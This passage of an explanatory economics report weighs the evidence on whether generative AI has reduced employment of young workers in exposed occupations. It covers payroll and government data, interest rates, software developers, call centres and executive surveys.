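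By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. It had grown by an average of 5 to 6 points a year until then, and it grew by about 4 points over the next eleven months. It is still widening but doesn't seem to be accelerating, even though AI has become much more capable and more people use it.

Most of the gap comes from hiring. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. A wave of layoffs would have increased departures.

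A young claims handler's prospects also depend on how her employer is doing. If insurers had a few bad years while builders had good ones, young office workers would fall behind young construction workers even without AI. Earlier versions of the study therefore compared occupations within the same firm. Suppose an insurer cuts its young maintenance staff by 10 percent and its young claims handlers by 25 percent. The comparison attributes a 10 percent cut to the firm's general trouble and counts only the claims handlers' further fall from 90 to 75 percent of their original number, a drop of about 17 percent. With this method, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a relative decline of 16 percent in the November 2025 version, up from 13 percent in the first version that August.

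The within-firm result now looks weaker. For the 2026 revision, the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing occupation codes. The estimates still point to a decline, but their precision depends on which firms are in the sample. The researchers' summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), acknowledges that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI has caused. They now lead with the 19 percent gap, which doesn't adjust for how individual firms are doing.

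### Where AI automates and where it augments

Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured automation using Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations. In occupations with an automation share one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 9.8 percentage points less. The difference was 3.6 points for people aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40.

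Augmentation was not clearly related to young workers' employment. Employment among people aged 41 to 49 grew 2.4 points more where the augmentation share was one standard deviation higher. Later Claude data give similar results.

This is the most direct evidence in the study that AI is responsible, because higher interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously hurt young people most in the occupations where Claude users delegate whole tasks. But we can't tell from a Claude conversation whose work it replaced, and the occupations differ in many other ways. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same contrast in a national survey. They found a difference in the same direction, but their estimate was imprecise and sensitive to trends from before ChatGPT.

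One possible reason young workers are more vulnerable is that they rely more on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. A chatbot can supply the tax rules a new accountant knows, but an accountant with 20 years' experience also knows which clients tend to forget about their foreign income. In the payroll data, young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge. That relationship is no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, so it may only show that graduate jobs in general have done badly.

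### Interest rates and the general hiring slowdown

Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet argue in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that the decline began too early for AI to be its main cause. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release and just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates. Among young software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the employment decline had happened by June 2023. OpenAI didn't launch its enterprise version of ChatGPT until that August, and it is hard to believe that firms across the country had already reorganised their work around a chatbot by June.

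They also show that a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to young people. Suppose an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for a year nobody is hired or dismissed. The 25-year-olds turn 26, and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. The next groups stay the same size because people move up into them from younger ages. In the actual data, postings for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

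Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than this ageing effect can explain. They find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where people often start work before 22. The overall gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

To test the interest-rate explanation directly, they compared occupations that had responded similarly to past rate changes. The table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell short of growth in the least exposed fifth, before and after such adjustments. It gives results for firms with continuous records since 2018 and since 2021.

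| Adjustment for differences between occupations | Gap, firms since 2018 (points) | Gap, firms since 2021 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes little difference. However, the measure of interest-rate sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries such as construction, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software companies and banks. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses a different method and attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment to interest rates.

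Hiring has also slowed across the economy. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, treats the low hiring rate as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties and finds no large AI-related job losses in high-tech industries. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute.

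The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* compares several possible causes of rising unemployment among young workers, including weaker overall demand for workers and rising demand for AI skills. Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication, reports that the bank's researchers, Rodgers and Kassens, attribute about a third of the rise among 18- to 24-year-olds to the demand for AI skills. But an employer who advertises for AI skills isn't necessarily using AI to replace junior staff, so this figure doesn't measure how many jobs AI has taken over.

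### Overhiring, education and earlier trends

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards, which could have hurt young programmers in particular. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out either computer occupations or technology firms, the gap hardly changed.

Leaving out technology firms wouldn't remove the effect of pandemic overhiring if banks and consultancies also hired too many people. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in a group of white-collar industries, including banking, insurance, software, consulting and law, peaked in November 2022 and had fallen by 1.9 percent by early 2026, while employment in the rest of the private sector rose by 4.1 percent. Axios mentions a correction after excessive pandemic hiring as one possible cause of the decline.

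Young workers in exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. Their employment, relative to that of young workers in the least exposed jobs, rose about 13 points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020. It has since fallen about 30 points, and was back to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. The end of the pandemic boom can therefore account for about 13 points of the fall, but not the other 17. Other changes that began during the pandemic, such as disrupted schooling or remote work, could explain part of that remainder.

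Researchers also disagree about whether remote work explains the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found a much weaker link after accounting for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll data, the link remained. The definition of a junior worker differs between the two data sources, which may explain part of the disagreement.

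Adjusting for education weakens the AI explanation the most, because it cuts the gap by half or more. Among occupations that employ mostly graduates, young workers' employment fell almost as much in the less exposed ones as in the more exposed ones. Something other than AI, such as poorer learning during the pandemic, could have hurt graduates' prospects. But AI is particularly good at what people learn in college, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the results with and without it as the two ends of a range.

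### Government data on young workers

ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, so researchers have looked for the same pattern in government data. Tucker used records that states and the Census Bureau compile from employers, and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the most exposed industries in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it was stable in less exposed industries. Hiring dropped almost immediately after the release, which is consistent with an effect of ChatGPT but also raises the Google economists' question of how firms could have reacted so fast.

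The American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's largest household survey, shows much weaker evidence of a gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in the ADP data was 13.2 points over roughly the same period.

| Sector | Gap in ADP data (points) | Gap in the national survey (points) |
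|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The two sources agree closely on the business services at the centre of the debate. They differ almost entirely on schools, hospitals and government, where the national survey shows young workers in exposed jobs doing better than other young workers. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of that difference. If the rest is real, some young people who would once have joined a bank or a consultancy may be working in a hospital's billing office instead.

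Meng and Chen compared recent years with earlier downturns. They calculated how far employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries had fallen relative to other industries, then subtracted the same figure for people aged 35 to 44. By the end of 2025, the relative decline was about 16 percent. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, when generative AI didn't exist, the same calculation gives declines of 15 to 18 percent.

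An employment gap like this one can therefore arise without AI. But in both earlier periods, employment of older workers in exposed industries also fell, while this time it seems to have held steady or risen slightly. The gap since 2022 is also unusually large for a period without a recession.

The results from a monthly household survey are less stable. The relative decline by September 2026 is about 12 percent when calculated from national employment totals, but only 2 percent, and indistinguishable from zero, when every combination of occupation, state and month counts equally.

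Evidence from individual firms is mixed too. Meng and Chen cite Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found slower junior hiring at US firms that adopted AI, and Baird and co-authors, who found that firms using Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no faster decline in young workers' share of employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. According to Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), demand for the most exposed roles has fallen relative to demand for the least exposed since late 2022, yet firms that adopted AI have grown faster than those that didn't. This may be because growing firms are quicker to adopt new tools.

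### Studies that find little change

Most measures of total employment and unemployment show no clear effect of AI. In a March 2026 report for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory introduced a measure called observed exposure. It counts a task only if AI could do it at least twice as fast as a person alone and people already use Claude for it at work. Automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. They then average the tasks in each occupation, weighting each task by the time workers spend on it.

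Observed exposure is much lower than theoretical exposure. In computing occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but observed exposure is only 33 percent. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have a measured exposure of zero.

Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among workers whose exposure score is zero. The difference in unemployment has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. The method could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point, so it would easily pick up a white-collar version of the Great Recession, in which unemployment among exposed workers doubled from 3 to 6 percent, but it might miss a rise of half a point.

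Relative to unexposed occupations, the share of 22- to 25-year-olds who start a job in a highly exposed occupation each month has averaged 14 percent below its 2022 level. The estimate is only just statistically significant, and there is no such fall for older workers. Unemployment figures can miss this kind of change, because a graduate who has never worked has no previous occupation to report, and one who returns to college isn't counted as unemployed.

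The Budget Lab at Yale instead tracks the mix of occupations across the whole workforce. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the share of people in the most vulnerable occupations should fall. One of the Lab's researchers wrote in a Brookings article that the job market had been broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Lab's June 2026 assessment still found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

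These results don't contradict the payroll study, which also finds no widespread job losses. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in ADP's data, so large changes in their employment barely affect the total. Atkinson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculates that even if every lost job among young, highly exposed workers had left someone unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

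### Starting pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear relationship between AI exposure and young workers' inflation-adjusted starting pay, although employers might be expected to offer less if they want fewer young workers. Among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Tucker also found slightly slower earnings growth for young workers in exposed industries.

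Steady pay is weak evidence that demand for workers hasn't fallen. Employers are often reluctant to lower the salary for a position, so they may hire fewer people at the usual rate. They may also pick stronger applicants when they have fewer openings, which would keep average pay up. The ADP figures leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in many exposed jobs and are easier to cut than salaries.

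### Software developers

The number of US programmers is still growing, but much more slowly than before. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) studies occupations in which programming is an important skill, which together employ about 3.7 percent of US workers. It aims to separate the effect of AI on programmers from the effect of problems in the industries that employ them.

To do this, they calculated how many programmers there would be if programmers had kept the same share of jobs in each industry. Suppose a contract software firm has 100 employees, of whom 45 are programmers, and shrinks to 90. At the old share, it would have 40 or 41 programmers. If it has only 36, the industry's decline explains four or five of the nine lost programming jobs, and something specific to programmers explains the rest.

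By this method, growth in programmer employment has been about 3 percentage points a year lower since ChatGPT's release than it would otherwise have been. AI is an obvious candidate for the cause, since programmers use it more than almost anyone, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The method would also pick up a correction in firms that had hired too many programmers relative to other staff. In addition, some people who write software with AI may have job titles other than programmer.

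TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, is more optimistic. It argues that better tools have made software cheaper and led to many new products, so demand has grown enough to employ more developers in total. Continued employment growth fits that argument so far. But demand may now be growing too slowly to offset the time AI saves, and growth in total employment can hide a shortage of junior openings.

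Young developers' base pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT's release, although the difference had shrunk by 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may mainly have stopped hiring lower-paid engineers, which would increase the average even if no one got a raise.

### Call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for automation because much of the work is answering similar questions by phone or chat, and a firm can send some of them to software without changing the rest of its business. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009.

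The decline in call-centre employment began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or shrank while other white-collar employment kept growing. A general downturn is therefore an unlikely explanation, but older kinds of automation and changes in where companies buy these services could also have contributed.

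In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the customer service agents who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent moved into technical support, customer success or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher.

In the Philippines, though, contact centres and similar business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to industry figures reported by The Straits Times. Growth of almost 4 percent makes it unlikely that AI is already wiping out the industry. The wider outsourcing industry has lowered its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, but reaching that upper figure would still require growth of about 4 percent a year.

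Both trends are possible if AI reduces the total amount of work while more of the remaining work moves abroad. Suppose an American bank has 100 agents in Ohio. If AI takes over 30 percent of the calls and the bank moves the rest to 70 agents in Manila, Ohio loses 100 jobs and Manila gains 70, a net loss of 30. AI may encourage such moves by making language less of a barrier. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily "when language can be traded more seamlessly".

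US figures are consistent with this, although they don't show where the work went. The number of customer service representatives fell about 4 percent, from 2.859 million in 2023 to 2.753 million, according to official figures in Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine. US politicians and regulators have proposed measures to keep call centres in the country, which could slow any shift abroad.

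Revelio Labs reports that the chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, thinks AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. Even the low end is several times larger than the fall in employment so far, but his company sells such services, and a cut in costs isn't the same as a cut in jobs.

### What executives report and expect

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, conducted with central banks between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, more than 90 percent of executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89 percent said it had not affected productivity, measured as sales per employee.

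They expect more from the next three years.

| Expected effect of AI over the next three years | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| Productivity, executives | +1.4 |
| Output, executives | +0.8 |
| Employment, executives | −0.7 |
| Employment, US employees | +0.5 |

Executives therefore expect to use a little over half of the productivity gain to produce more and the rest to employ fewer people. Across the four countries, a 0.7 percent fall in employment would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028. Spread over three years, the fall is less than a quarter of a percent a year, which most firms could manage without dismissing anyone.

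Employees were more optimistic than executives, but the two employment figures aren't fully comparable because only the US survey included employees. Employees may also know less than executives about their firm's plans. But executives can't easily predict what competitors will do, and the survey leaves out firms that don't exist yet.

Executives in hotels, restaurants, wholesale and retail expect larger cuts than average. The expected losses therefore aren't concentrated in offices, and the 0.7 percent is not a forecast for white-collar work.

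Executives' reports of no effect on productivity are harder to reconcile with workers' reports, which imply a gain of up to about 1.8 percent in the United States. Executives may not notice a gain that small, or workers' reports may overstate it.

### Why hiring changes before layoffs

An employer that needs slightly fewer people can usually wait for some to leave. Turnover in US call centres is 30 to 45 percent a year, according to Contact Center Pipeline. At 30 percent, a centre with 100 agents loses 30 a year. If AI reduces the number of agents it needs by 5 percent, the centre can hire 25 replacements instead of 30, which cuts hiring by 17 percent without any dismissals.

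A fall in labour demand reduces hiring by a larger percentage where fewer people leave. If ten out of 100 accountants leave an office each year and it needs 3 percent fewer, it hires seven people instead of ten. The 3 percent fall in labour demand cuts hiring by 30 percent, which hurts young people most if most new hires are young. The next year, if the office still needs 97 accountants, hiring returns almost to normal, although the three lost positions don't come back. Tucker found something similar in the government data. By early 2025, the rate at which exposed industries hired young people had largely recovered, but mainly because those industries employed fewer young people.

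Firms that are unsure how well AI will work also have good reasons to cut hiring before they dismiss staff. A manager can fill an empty post later, but dismissing an experienced accountant may mean paying severance and losing her knowledge of her clients. A shortage of openings could therefore be an early sign of AI's effect on jobs, but it is hard to distinguish from the effect of an uncertain economy, which gives firms the same reasons to wait.

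This adjustment has a limit, because the accounting office can shrink by at most 10 percent a year without layoffs. If AI reduces the number of staff it needs by 15 percent in a year, it has to dismiss people even if it hires nobody. Layoffs could therefore stay low for years and then rise quickly. Their absence so far shows only that any fall in demand for staff has been slow enough for normal turnover to absorb.

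### Why small effects fit very different futures

A small average effect today could grow into a modest long-run effect or a large one. Suppose AI lowers white-collar employment by 0.1 percent in its first year. The table compares a path where AI lowers employment by another 0.1 percent each year with one where the total effect doubles each year.

| Year | Steady path, fall in employment (%) | Doubling path, fall in employment (%) |
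|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 12.8 |

The Danish study could detect only effects larger than about 2 percent. A study with that precision would detect no effect on either path for the first five years, but by the eighth year the doubling path would have eliminated 16 times as many jobs as the other path. Waiting for a clear result in total employment could therefore leave little time to respond.

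The gap among young workers has so far grown at a fairly steady pace, which is some evidence against the doubling path. But it began to open before most firms used AI, so other causes may have driven much of the early growth. If those causes are now fading while AI's effect grows, the gap could keep growing steadily even as AI's contribution to it accelerates.
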